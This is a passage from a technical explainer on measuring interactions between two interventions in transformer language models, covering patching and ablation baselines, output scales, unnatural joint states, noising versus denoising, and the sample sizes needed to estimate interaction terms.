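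In the toy network, the rise in D and the fall in I happen at the same layer, but they can be far apart. Suppose attention copies two words separately to the last position at layer 6, and an MLP there combines them at layer 20. Patching the words at their original positions has no effect after layer 6, so I falls to zero there, but D at the last position stays at zero until layer 20. D can also rise before I falls. If one attention head combines the two words at layer 5 and another reads the same words again at layer 15, D rises at layer 5 while I may stay above zero until layer 15. I falls when later layers stop depending on the two patched states, which may be because they have already used the information or because it is now stored elsewhere.

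The measured effect in an intervention sweep can also start near zero if the patches are at a position that the information has not yet reached. Arora and colleagues replaced the last token's vector with its average over all prompts plus a single interaction part. With a part that the model barely uses, accuracy fell sharply only from around layers 14 and 15. When the patch was at an earlier layer, later layers could still get the information from the months' positions. Patching at the words' positions avoids this problem.

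### Fresh and inherited interaction

In the toy network, layer 3 only adds half of y to y, but D still grows from 6 to 9 there because the layer enlarges an interaction that layer 2 created. A few lines of algebra separate the effect of enlarging an existing interaction from that of creating a new one.

Let h stand for the residual stream at all positions before a layer, and F(h) for everything the layer adds, including the effects of its normalization steps. The stream after the layer is h + F(h) in every cell, so taking the four-cell contrast of both sides gives

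D after = D before + [F(h11) − F(h10) − F(h01) + F(h00)].

The bracket is the four-cell contrast of the layer's own output. To split it, calculate the stream that the joint run would have if the two interventions had been exactly additive up to this point:

ĥ = h10 + h01 − h00.

The actual joint stream h11 is ĥ plus the existing D. Adding and subtracting F(ĥ) splits the bracket into two terms:

- **Fresh interaction:** F(ĥ) − F(h10) − F(h01) + F(h00)
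- **Response to inherited interaction:** F(h11) − F(ĥ)

The fresh term is the interaction that the layer would create from additive inputs. The response term is zero if there was no interaction before the layer, so it counts as inherited. The total inherited interaction after the layer is this response plus the D from before the layer, which the residual stream carries forward.

D is zero before layer 2 of the toy network, so all 6 units of interaction that appear there are fresh. At layer 3, y is 11 in the joint run but 5 in the additive prediction. The layer adds 5.5 in the joint run and 2.5 in the additive prediction, so its response to the inherited interaction is 5.5 − 2.5 = 3. The fresh term is 2.5 − 1 − 1.5 + 0 = 0, as it is for any linear layer.

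The split requires evaluating each layer once more, on ĥ, which adds about one forward pass to the readout sweep. The experimenter must calculate ĥ at every position, because attention can copy an interaction from one position to another. An interaction that attention copies from "Spain" to "is" counts as inherited at "is", even if D was previously zero there. The same algebra works for each half of a layer separately. In the equations that Vaidyanathan and colleagues use, attention adds its output to the stream before the MLP takes the stream as input, so an experimenter can calculate D between the two and see which half created the interaction.

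The split depends on a choice about how to treat products. Suppose layer 3 added a × y instead of 0.5y. It would add 22 in the joint run and 10 at the additive prediction, so the response to inherited interaction would be 12. But with a at its original value of 0, the same 6 units of inherited interaction would produce no response. The 12 units therefore depend on both the earlier interaction and a, but the formula includes all of them in the inherited part. A second weakness is that ĥ is calculated and may be unlike any state the network normally reaches, especially when D is large.

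The experimenter can test whether later layers depend on an interaction already present at a chosen layer. In the joint run, they replace h11 with ĥ after that layer and let the network continue. The resulting change in the output is the part of I that depended on the interaction at that layer.

Arora and colleagues ran a similar test with three factors. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, they removed the part of the last token's vector that depends jointly on the first two months. They then ran the remaining layers and recalculated the interactions at each one. The part that depends jointly on all three months no longer grew sharply around layer 18, and its share of the variance stayed far below normal after that. The model therefore builds most of the three-way interaction from the earlier two-way one, instead of calculating it separately from the three months.

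### The earliest possible layer

A transformer's architecture limits where an interaction can first appear. In the table, a patch "after layer 5" changes the stream between layers 5 and 6, and a change to the input words counts as a patch after layer 0. The last row assumes the later patch adds a fixed vector instead of replacing the existing one.

| Location of the two patches | Earliest layer with nonzero D | Positions where D can be nonzero |
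|---|---|---|
| Same position, both after layer p | p + 1 | That position and later ones |
| Different positions, both after layer p | p + 1 | The later of the two positions and any after it |
| After layer p and after a deeper layer q | q + 1 | The later of the two positions and any after it |

When both patches are at the same position, the next layer's normalization step processes the two changes together. When they are at different positions, attention has to combine them, which it can do within a single layer. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) derives an exact formula for how an attention head's output responds to a small change at an earlier token. The response is proportional to the head's attention weight on that token, which depends on the query, a vector computed at the attending position. A patch at the attending position changes the query, and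 so changes the effect of a patch at the earlier token.

Attention never reads later positions, so in the example about Spain and Italy, D can be nonzero at "Spain" and "is" but must be zero at "The", "capital" and "of" in every layer. A clearly nonzero value at any of those last three positions indicates a mistake in the code.

In most transformers, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added to it, so both attention and the MLP in layer p + 1 can contribute to an interaction between patches at different positions. In models such as Pythia, attention and the MLP read the same input in parallel. The MLP in layer p + 1 therefore receives only the patch at its own position, and the first MLP that can combine the two patches is in layer p + 2.

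These are the earliest depths at which the architecture allows the two changes to combine. A trained network may combine them much later, and identifying the layer where D first differs meaningfully from zero requires a threshold.

### When a later patch erases an earlier one

As the earlier example of two linear components showed, overwriting can produce an interaction by itself. Suppose one patch changes the vector at "is" after layer 5, and another replaces the whole vector at "is" after layer 10. Because "is" is the last token, no other position can hold any effect of the early patch. The late patch erases that effect completely, so the joint run gives the same output as the late patch alone. With the early patch as the first factor, Y11 = Y01, and

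I = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00 = −(Y10 − Y00).

If the early patch alone raises the logit difference by 2, I is −2, whatever the late patch contains.

The readout sweep can reveal the problem. Immediately after the late patch, D at "is" jumps to −(h10 − h00), the early patch's effect with its sign reversed, whereas an interaction that the network computes cannot appear until the next layer. Another check uses a late patch that adds a fixed difference, so that any remaining interaction comes from the network. In an intervention sweep with both patches at the same depth but different positions, neither patch can erase the other's effects.

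The late patch often erases only part of the early patch's effect. If the early patch is at "Spain" and the late patch is at "is", the late patch removes only the effects that have already reached "is". Likewise, overwriting the output of one attention head removes only the effects that pass through that head.

Partial erasure makes ablation experiments harder to interpret when the components form a chain. In the task about John and Mary, four attention heads in GPT-2 small use information about the repeated name from nine earlier heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 36 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and found that each head mattered less when the other was already ablated. In the sign convention of I, the interactions range from +0.004 to +0.503 in logit difference. The later heads may combine the earlier heads' information with something else, but partial erasure alone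 would also give positive values when both heads help the model. The measurements show that the heads depend on one another but do not distinguish between these two explanations.

### Ablations in several layers

Khemais studies what happens when an experimenter ablates components in several layers at once. The analysis starts from a simple prediction, in which removing a component takes away its direct contribution to the output and every other component continues to contribute exactly what it did in the intact network. The real network departs from this prediction because the remaining components respond to the change. Khemais divides the total error into two kinds of term:

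- **Same-block terms:** for each affected layer, the error when the experimenter makes only that layer's ablations.
- **Cross-layer remainder:** the additional error when the experimenter makes all the ablations together.

When the ablations affect two layers, the remainder is the same four-cell contrast as I, with each layer's set of ablations as one factor. When they affect more than two layers, the remainder combines all the interactions between layers into one number.

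A same-block term can be nonzero even when there is only one ablation, so it doesn't measure an interaction between two interventions. In the earlier example of two linear components, suppose the component being copied is an MLP. The simple prediction is that ablating the MLP lowers the output from 2 to 1, but the output falls to 0, so the same-block term is −1. This contradicts the paper's claim that the term is zero for any layer when the experimenter ablates only that layer's MLP. The claim holds if the layer feeds directly into the output, but otherwise later layers can respond to the missing MLP and make the term nonzero.

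Khemais measured both kinds of term in five small transformers, each with four layers, trained to look up values in a short list. Khemais tested 18 sets of ablations that affected more than one layer, using 80 pairs of inputs for each set, for a total of 1,440 measurements. The median size was 0.30 logits for the total error, 0.31 for the sum of the same-block terms, and 0.59 for the cross-layer remainder. The same-block sum and the remainder often had opposite signs and partly cancelled. When Khemais ablated two attention heads in different layers of one network, the median same-block sum was 3.85 logits, but the median total was only 0.11. A small total error is therefore poor evidence that ablations in different layers do not interact.

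Khemais also looks for a way to bound the remainder without measuring it. This would require multiplying the bounds for every layer between the two ablations. Even for a single attention head in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model, the tighter of two bounds exceeded the measured response by a median factor of 71. The paper does not test the product over many layers, which could be too loose to be useful.

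For the same Qwen model, Khemais reports the interaction between one attention head and one MLP on each of three prompts about who gave an item to whom. The size of I was 12%, 33% and 7% of the combined size of the two separate effects. In the first two cases, the MLP was in layer 22 or 23, before the head in layer 25. Ablating the MLP therefore changes what the head would have written, so zeroing the head's output removes a different amount in the joint run. Later layers might also combine the two changes nonlinearly. The four outputs aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but a readout sweep could be. An interaction caused by erasing the head's output appears as soon as that output is overwritten, while one created by later layers appears only after those layers.

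## How do the baseline and the output scale change the result?

A 2×2 experiment requires choosing what to replace each component with and how to measure the output. Either choice can change the size of the interaction term, and even its sign. Suppose a network multiplies two internal values, currently x = 2 and y = 3. The table gives I for three common ways of replacing them.

| Replacement | New x | New y | Y00 | Y10 | Y01 | Y11 | I |
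|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from another prompt | 5 | 7 | 6 | 15 | 14 | 35 | +12 |
| Zeros | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| Averages over a dataset | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 8 | −2 |

The network does the same multiplication each time. I is again the product of the two changes, and the baseline determines both.

### Six kinds of baseline

In each of these designs, "off" is the component's ordinary activation on the base prompt. The designs differ in what "on" means.

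| Baseline | What the experimenter writes into a component | What the joint run contains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Neither component's output |
| Mean | Its average output over a dataset | Two averages |
| Resampled | Its output on a randomly chosen prompt | Outputs from one random prompt, or from two |
| Matched prompt | Its output on a prompt that differs in one chosen respect | Both chosen changes |
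| Gaussian noise | Its output after random noise disrupts the embeddings of key words | Two outputs from a disrupted run |
| Steering vector | Its current output plus a fixed vector | Both added vectors |

Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including any part that is the same for every prompt and that later layers rely on. Mean ablation keeps that constant part, but an average of several activations may be unlike any of them. Suppose x is −1 on half of all inputs and +1 on the rest, and the network computes x² × y, with y = 1. Since x² is always 1, x doesn't affect the output on any real input, yet replacing x with its mean of 0 changes the output to 0. If the second intervention sets y to 0, the outputs with neither intervention, only the first, only the second, and both are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so I = 1. If x is resampled instead, they are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so I = 0.

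Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out another limitation of mean ablation. No input produces the average activation, so there is no corrupted prompt on which to run the rest of the model. The experimenter can therefore ablate components in a clean run, but cannot do the reverse experiment. Zero ablation has the same limitation.

Resampling uses activations that the component actually produces, but the experimenter still has to decide whether to take both components' values from the same random prompt. If the two components normally carry the same information, values from different prompts will conflict, and the measured interaction will include the network's response to that conflict.

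Matched prompts give the most control, because the experimenter chooses what differs. Even within one task, the result can depend on which words are changed. Zhang and Nanda studied the sentence about John and Mary, in which three attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. Patching missed most of these heads when they replaced the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every method they tried found all three when they changed the first mentions of the two names instead.

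Gaussian noise needs no second prompt. Researchers usually run the noised prompt and restore clean activations one at a time. But the noise can disrupt the mechanism under study as well as remove information. On 500 clean prompts, the copying heads gave the right name 58% of their attention on average. After a swap of names, they attended in the same way with the names' roles exchanged. Under noise, they gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the earlier heads that normally direct this attention, they recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 under noise.

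The choice of baseline also affects where an effect appears to be. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, while the model recalled facts. The peak effect in the early-middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with matched prompts. In some arithmetic tasks, however, matched prompts gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend matched prompts wherever suitable ones exist, but they do not conclude that the noise results are wrong.

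Steering vectors add to an activation instead of replacing it, so one cannot overwrite another at the same position. Feng and Steinhardt exchanged tags by adding vectors in this way. Experimenters can set a steering vector's strength freely, so they can easily push a network far from its usual states.

### Joint states that no input produces

In the example with donor prompts about the language of Spain and the capital of Italy, the natural prompt "The language of Italy is" contains both changes. The experimenter can run that prompt normally and compare the result with the joint cell. Many pairs of changes have no such prompt. In the task about John and Mary, one donor prompt might move the repeated name from second place to first, and another might have no repeated name. No sentence has both properties, so applying both patches puts the network in a state that no input produces.

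Values can also be incompatible without any obvious contradiction in the text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a short geometric proof. If the natural activations of some class fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of the point at the right edge with the second coordinate of the point at the top gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The proof extends to every shape except a box aligned with the axes, where every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the other.

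In a 2×2 experiment, this geometry can put only the joint run outside the natural range. Suppose the disc has radius 1 and centre (0, 0), and the base activation is at the centre. One intervention sets the first coordinate, x, to 0.9, and the other sets the second, y, to 0.9. Both single runs stay inside the disc, but the joint run is 1.27 from the centre. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(x + y − 1.5). Inside the disc, x + y never exceeds 1.42, so the unit is inactive on every natural input. In the joint run it outputs 0.3, so the network does produce an interaction of I = 0.3, though never when it processes natural text.

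Grant and colleagues measured how far three popular methods, including a replication of Feng and Steinhardt's, move activations from their natural distribution. In all three cases, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. This does not invalidate the original findings. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if the later computation does not use it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs do not. Whether a departure does harm depends on the claim being made. If the layers after some point do not use part of a vector, that part cannot affect I, but it still counts in full towards D, the interaction vector.

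*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, includes a check for such departures. It fits a normal distribution to a component's clean activations and calculates the Mahalanobis distance of each patched activation a:

m = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the clean activations and Σ their covariance matrix. By default, the library flags distances above 2. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output.

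A cutoff of 2 suits a single number but is too low for a long vector. A vector with k normally distributed entries has a typical distance of about √k, which is 28 for the 768 entries of GPT-2 small's residual stream, so the default would flag nearly every clean activation. It is better to set the cutoff using clean activations held out from estimating μ and Σ. The label "pernicious" also needs caution, since a patch with a large effect may reveal a real mechanism. For a 2×2 experiment, it is best to calculate the distance in all four cells and again in later layers, because two patches at different positions can each look natural where they enter and still produce an unnatural state where attention combines them.

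### Noising and denoising two components

When an experimenter patches two components, the rest of the model is a third factor. Write the output as Y with three digits. The first two show whether components A and B have their clean (1) or corrupted (0) values, and the third shows which prompt the rest of the model runs on. The two experiments measure

- **Denoising:** Y110 − Y100 − Y010 + Y000
- **Noising:** Y111 − Y101 − Y011 + Y001

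The second expression minus the first is the three-way interaction of A, B and the rest of the model. Noising and denoising give the same I only if this interaction is zero.

The difference can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of A, B and the rest are clean.

| A | B | Rest corrupted | Rest clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| clean | corrupted | 0 | 1 |
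| corrupted | clean | 0 | 1 |
| clean | clean | 1 | 1 |

A and B form an AND gate (I = +1) when the rest of the network is corrupted and an OR gate (I = −1) when it is clean, so the three-way interaction is −2. Whether A and B depend on each other or back each other up therefore depends on the state of the rest of the network.

The comparison between noising and denoising is exact if the experimenter writes a stored value into both components in every run. In an ordinary noising run that patches only A, a later component B recomputes from the corrupted A and loses its clean value. This recomputation can also make the noising and denoising results differ. Measuring all eight cells takes only the four noising runs and the four denoising runs.

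### Similar prompts and small interactions

For a single component, the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus I, so interactions can change which components look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small by each effect and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

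| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One pronoun changes | 0.603 |
| Later year | The starting year changes to one ending in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Unrelated names replace both, and none repeats | 0.509 |

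Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that agreement depends on how similar the prompts are. The two indirect-object rows are the best evidence because they share a model and a task. The gender-bias row fits less well, since changing one pronoun is a small edit. One possible reason is that a rank correlation gives every head equal weight. Most heads have little effect on a given task, so even tiny interactions can reorder them. The correlation therefore does not measure the size of the interactions. In larger models the correlation fell further, to 0.15 for unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the later-year task in GPT-2 XL.

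Using very similar prompts would keep interactions small, but it could also hide part of the mechanism. In GPT-2 small, nine heads help detect a repeated name and pass on its position. When the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names, all nine rank among the top 26 heads under noising, but only one does under denoising. This is because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for a restored head to detect. When the names are swapped instead, both prompts contain a repeated name and the interactions nearly vanish, but four of the nine heads drop out of the top 26 even under noising, including one that ranked second with unrelated names.

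Vaidyanathan and colleagues also varied the distance directly. They chose six heads with different roles in the indirect-object task and moved each head's activation in steps from its clean value to its corrupted one. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. This fits the curvature identity, because only one of the two changes grew. In the multiplication example, halving the change in x alone halves I.

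### A grid of intervention strengths

A single 2×2 experiment measures the interaction at one pair of strengths. A grid of strengths shows whether the result is particular to that pair. If g(s, t) is the output with the first intervention at strength s and the second at strength t, the interaction at those strengths is

I(s, t) = g(s, t) − g(s, 0) − g(0, t) + g(0, 0).

The table gives this for four simple functions.

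| Output | I(½, ½) | I(1, ½) | I(½, 1) | I(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s × t | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ReLU(s + t − 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ReLU(s + t − 1.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| s × t × (1 − t) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The first two functions have the same interaction at full strength, but only the second has a threshold. In the third row, the interaction appears only when both interventions are at full strength, which is a reason to check whether the joint state is natural. The fourth row is the earlier example in which full-strength patches miss an interaction.

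Strengths of 0, ½ and 1 are a reasonable minimum. In an intervention sweep, they require eight patched runs per layer instead of three, so Llama-3.1-8B needs 259 forward passes instead of 99. One weakness of intermediate strengths is that the vector halfway between "Spain" and "Italy" may not represent any country. Strengths above 1 are riskier. Grant and colleagues cite patching experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

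### Why patching and ablation disagree

Researchers often use patching and ablation as two tests of the same thing, a component's importance. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that they measure different quantities even in a network with no interactions. Suppose a component adds α(x) times a fixed vector to the residual stream on input x, and each unit of α moves the output by β. Then

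- patching from a donor prompt moves the output by β × (α(donor) − α(receiver)),
- ablating the component moves it by −β × α(receiver).

Patching measures a difference between two prompts, and ablation measures a level on one prompt. Neither limits the size of the other.

Khemais constructs a case in which patching any single component reverses the model's decision, but ablating it does not. A slightly altered version shows how this can affect an interaction. Two components each have β = 1, with α = 1 on the donor prompt and α = −0.6 on the receiver. The output starts at −1, and the model changes its answer if the output becomes positive.

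| | Neither | One component | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with patching | −1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Output with ablation | −1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The output is additive in both rows, so I = 0, but the decision is not additive. If a changed answer counts as 1, patching gives 0, 1, 1 and 1 in the four cells, so I = −1. Ablation gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, so I = +1. The two components look redundant in one experiment and jointly necessary in the other, although they do not interact.

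The disagreement comes from the value that replaces the original one, not from whether the ablation edits weights or activations. Khemais proves that projecting a direction out of one component's output weights has exactly the same effect as projecting it out of the component's activation. In five small transformers, the results of the two procedures never differed by more than 0.000008 logits.

The disagreement also appears in trained networks. Khemais trained a small transformer to look up values in a list, with a marker that indicated whether to decode the key first. Patching in one MLP's activations from the other type of prompt changed 85% of the answers, with a median recovery of 1.043, where 1 is full recovery. Ablating the same MLP left 57% of answers correct.

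In a second experiment, on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Khemais used five pairs of prompts about who gave an item to whom. For each pair, a search found six components that recovered between 67% and 100% of the output difference when patched together. Khemais then set the same six components to zero. The sizes of the two effects differed by 0.678, 0.489, 0.546, 0.852 and 0.224, where full recovery counts as 1. These gaps do not cleanly test the formulas, because Khemais patched components in one prompt of each pair and set them to zero in the other, and because the effect of setting six components to zero together includes any interactions among them. The gaps do show that one procedure is a poor substitute for the other.

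### Choosing an output scale

Other output scales can create an interaction, just as converting an additive score into a probability did in the logistic example. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and each intervention adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of the correct answer.

| Output | Y00 | Y10 | Y01 | Y11 | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
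| Log-probability | −0.693 | −0.127 | −0.127 | −0.018 | −0.457 |
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.280 |
| Accuracy (a tie counts as half) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

Medical researchers also have to choose a scale, and *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives an interaction formula for each of three. On the additive scale, the formula for response rates is the same as I, which matches the probability row. On the risk-ratio scale, the formula is p11 × p00 / (p10 × p01), where 1 would mean no interaction. Here it gives 0.633, and the logarithm of 0.633 is −0.457, the result for log-probability. The third scale uses the same ratio but replaces each p with the odds p/(1 − p), which gives exactly 1. This matches the zero for logit difference, because a logit difference between two options is the logarithm of the odds.

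Each scale has its own weaknesses:

- **Single logit.** Adding the same number to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged. A patch that shifts all logits together therefore appears to have an effect, although the model's predictions stay the same.
- **Logit difference.** This removes such shared shifts and is linear in the final residual stream, apart from the last normalization step. But damage to the model can also shrink it. If either of two ablations wrecks the model, the logit difference might be 4, 0, 0 and 0, which gives I = +4, as an AND gate would.
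- **Log-probability.** This depends on every token in the vocabulary, so a patch that affects only an unrelated word can change it. It also levels off as the answer becomes nearly certain.
- **Probability.** This levels off at both ends, so it can hide effects when the answer is already very likely or very unlikely.
- **Accuracy.** This ignores any change that does not alter the top answer, and exaggerates whichever change happens to do so.

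The experimenter can check whether general damage caused a fall in the logit difference by looking at the two logits separately and repeating the experiment with random vectors of the same size. Feng and Steinhardt ran the random-vector control.

Zhang and Nanda found a case where measuring probability failed to detect a component because probability cannot fall below zero. One head in GPT-2 small pushes the model away from the right name. In the corrupted runs that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so a patch could not lower it by more than that. The head's measured effect was −0.022, within two standard deviations of the average head's, and they detected it only when they used logit difference instead. For the same reason, two harmful components that each bring a small probability close to zero will appear redundant.

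Measuring in probability may also have enlarged one well-known joint effect. Zhang and Nanda restored the MLPs of several neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL together and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. Measured in probability, the peak of the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the sum for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. When the right answer starts with a low probability, interventions whose effects on its logit simply add can have a more than additive effect on its probability. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher across all the measures they tried. Restoring several layers together also blocks corrupted information from passing between them, and the layers may compute something together.

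In a sweep across layers, measuring the output on the wrong scale can produce an interaction at every depth. If the experimenter adds both vectors after the last layer, no attention head or MLP can combine them, but with the values in the table, the interaction measured in probability is still I = −0.280. The curve of I against depth then never falls to zero, even where the logit difference is additive.

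### Interactions that rescaling can remove

*Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated observations in which log y is the sum of two variables and noise. The interaction is significant in a regression of y but not in a regression of log y (p = 0.57). Conversely, *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* points out that any nonlinear rescaling of an additive outcome creates an interaction that a large enough study will detect.

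Saying that two interventions "do not interact" is therefore incomplete without a scale. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. The algebra is short. No interaction on the additive scale means Y11 = Y10 + Y01 − Y00, and none on the multiplicative scale means Y11 × Y00 = Y10 × Y01. Substituting the first into the second gives

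(Y10 − Y00) × (Y01 − Y00) = 0,

so at least one of the interventions must have no effect by itself.

The sign of an interaction can depend on the scale. Berrington de González and Cox describe a study of lung cancer in which the relative risk was 21.7 for smokers, 10.2 for people exposed to asbestos and 43.1 for people with both risk factors, compared with 1 for people with neither. The relative risk for people with both would have been 30.9 if the effects were additive and 221.3 if they were multiplicative. The interaction is therefore positive on the additive scale, although not statistically significant, and negative on the multiplicative scale.

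No increasing transformation can remove a crossover interaction, in which one intervention reverses the direction of the other's effect. To see why, let T be any increasing transformation. Additivity on the new scale requires

T(Y11) + T(Y00) = T(Y10) + T(Y01).

Suppose the first intervention raises the output when the second is off and lowers it when the second is on. Then Y10 > Y00 and Y01 > Y11. T preserves both inequalities, so T(Y10) + T(Y01) is always greater than T(Y00) + T(Y11). If each intervention instead changes the output in the same direction whether the other is on or off, one pair of cells lies between the other two, and some order-preserving T makes the two sums equal.

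This rule sorts the experiments described so far:

- **Alice and Bob.** Exchanging the names' tags ruins the answer when the countries' tags are in place and restores it when they are not. No rescaling of accuracy can remove this interaction.
- **The 26 circuit heads and the other 118.** Noising the other heads lowers the logit difference when the circuit is intact and raises it when it is not, so this is also a crossover.
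- **MLP1 and MLP2.** Ablating either one lowers the logit difference whether or not the other is intact. The evidence that they partly duplicate each other therefore depends on accepting logit difference as the right scale.

An interaction can be real even if changing the output scale removes it. For example, outputs of 0 with neither intervention, 0.01 with either one alone and 1 with both nearly form an AND gate, but a transformation that keeps 0 and 1 fixed and moves 0.01 to 0.5 makes them additive. Berrington de González and Cox warn against using a scale that is hard to interpret to achieve additivity. They also note that accepting only crossovers as evidence would miss important interactions.

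It is better to choose a scale that fits the research question. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, recommends the additive scale for public health questions, where the number of people affected matters. It recommends the multiplicative scale for its own theory, in which early risks create a vulnerable group and later factors act on it. Similar reasoning applies to networks. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so logit difference suits questions about mechanism. Probability or accuracy suits questions about behaviour, such as how often two edits together make a model give a wrong answer.

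### What to fix in advance

An experimenter who tries several baselines and scales can usually find one that gives an interaction. One of Khemais's results shows how easily a pattern found afterwards can mislead. In 14 ablation experiments, the size of the interaction seemed to separate cleanly the cases where a simple additive model predicted the network's answers from those where it failed, with no cases between 6.78 and 9.95 logits. When Khemais applied that rule unchanged to 39 experiments, including 25 new ones, nine broke the rule and seven fell inside the gap. Larger interactions still went with worse predictions (a rank correlation of −0.83).

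Before running the four cells, the experimenter should write down:

- the base and donor prompts, and whether both patches come from the same donor;
- the value that replaces each activation, and the strengths to test;
- the main output scale, and the reason for choosing it;
- the cutoff for treating a joint state as unnatural, taken from clean activations.

Matched prompts and logit difference are sensible defaults for the main analysis. Running the experiment in both the noising and denoising directions is useful because the eight cells also give the three-way interaction with the rest of the model. A second baseline, such as resampling, shows whether the result depends on one choice of donor. If the experimenter saves the logits, changing the output scale needs no further runs. A report can then give all four cells in both logit difference and probability, and state whether either intervention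 reverses the other's effect.

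## How is the interaction estimated and told apart from noise?

For a single prompt with fixed donors, four forward passes give I exactly, apart from rounding error. Experimenters usually want a conclusion about a whole class of prompts, so they average I over a sample. That average varies for several reasons, and a deterministic forward pass, in which the same input always gives the same output, removes only some of them.

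| Source of variation | Does a deterministic forward pass remove it? |
|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | No |
| Choice of donor activations | No |
| Sampled text | Yes, if the experimenter measures logits instead of generating text |
| Random seeds | Yes for seeds that control sampling, no for seeds that control the choice of prompts or the training of the model |
| Numerical rounding | No, the same errors occur every time |

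Often several donors would work equally well, such as "Italy" or "Portugal" instead of "Spain". If one is drawn at random for each prompt, the standard error includes the variation between donors. The standard error measures how far the sample average typically falls from the average over all such prompts.

### Running every prompt in all four cells

In a medical trial, each person belongs to only one cell. Walwyn and colleagues give a simplified example from a trial with 1,310 smokers. One factor was text messages meant to increase people's capability to stop smoking, and the other was text messages meant to increase their opportunity. A month later, 41% of the people who received neither were abstinent, compared with 43% for either kind alone and 31% for both. The interaction I is 31 − 43 − 43 + 41 = −14 percentage points.

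If the output has variance σ² within each cell, the average of n observations has variance σ²/n. The variances of independent averages add, even where the formula subtracts the averages themselves, so

Var(I) = σ²/n + σ²/n + σ²/n + σ²/n = 4σ²/n.

The standard error is the square root, 2σ/√n. For the smokers it would be about 5.4 percentage points with equal groups.

The same prompt can be run in all four cells, so the experimenter calculates I for each prompt and averages the results. The standard error of this average is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of I across the n prompts. Anything that raises or lowers all four of a prompt's outputs equally, such as an easy question, cancels out of I. If the outputs in each cell have variance σ² and every pair of cells has correlation ρ across prompts, the variance of I for a single prompt is 4σ²(1 − ρ).

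Suppose σ = 2 and n = 200. With independent cells, the standard error is √(4 × 4/200) = 0.283. If I is instead computed within each prompt and its values have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.5/√200 = 0.035. Independent cells would need 64 times as many observations per cell to reach the same precision.

In the experiment on GPT-2 small's 26 circuit heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs and report 95% intervals of ±0.14 for the effect of noising the circuit, ±0.08 for noising the other heads, and ±0.15 for noising all the heads together. Combining these intervals as if they came from separate prompts would give ±0.22 for the interaction. Calculating the interaction within each pair gave a narrower interval of ±0.08.

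### Why interactions need more data

A main effect is the average of two simple effects, and the interaction I is their difference. With independent cells, each simple effect has variance 2σ²/n. Their average has variance σ²/n and their difference has variance 4σ²/n, so the standard error of I is twice that of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as high. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times the sample. Reporting I/2 instead doesn't change the ratio, because it halves both the estimate and its standard error.

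The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that a study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half its size. Interaction estimates that do reach statistical significance are, on average, more than three times the true value. The required sample size grows quickly as the interaction shrinks. The sample-size table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* lists 664 participants for an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations and 10,624 for one of 0.15.

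Sixteen is a rule of thumb that depends on the assumed size of the interaction. The factor is four if the interaction I equals the main effect, and one if it is twice the main effect. Patching can also change the ratio of the standard errors, because the four outputs for a prompt may not be equally correlated. In the experiment on the circuit heads, the interval for the interaction was narrower than the one for noising the circuit alone.

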